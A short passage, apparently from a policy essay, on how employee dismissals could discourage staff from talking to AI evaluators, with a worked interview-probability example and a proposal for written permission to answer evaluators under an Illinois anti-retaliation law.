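The dismissals could weaken future assessments whoever is right, because employees may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less. In the earlier example, where one relevant employee in ten could contradict the official answers, ten random interviews had a 65% chance of reaching such a person. If half of those who know keep quiet, the chance of hearing about the problem drops to 40%. If nobody spoke up, the evaluator would report ten reassuring interviews, and a reader could not tell how many of the ten employees had been afraid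 to answer.

The Illinois Act bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose activities that violate it. That may not protect an engineer who helps an evaluator understand how a monitor works, since a badly designed monitor does not necessarily break the law. A developer could address this by giving staff written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, except on a short list of subjects. The evaluator could then publish the list.
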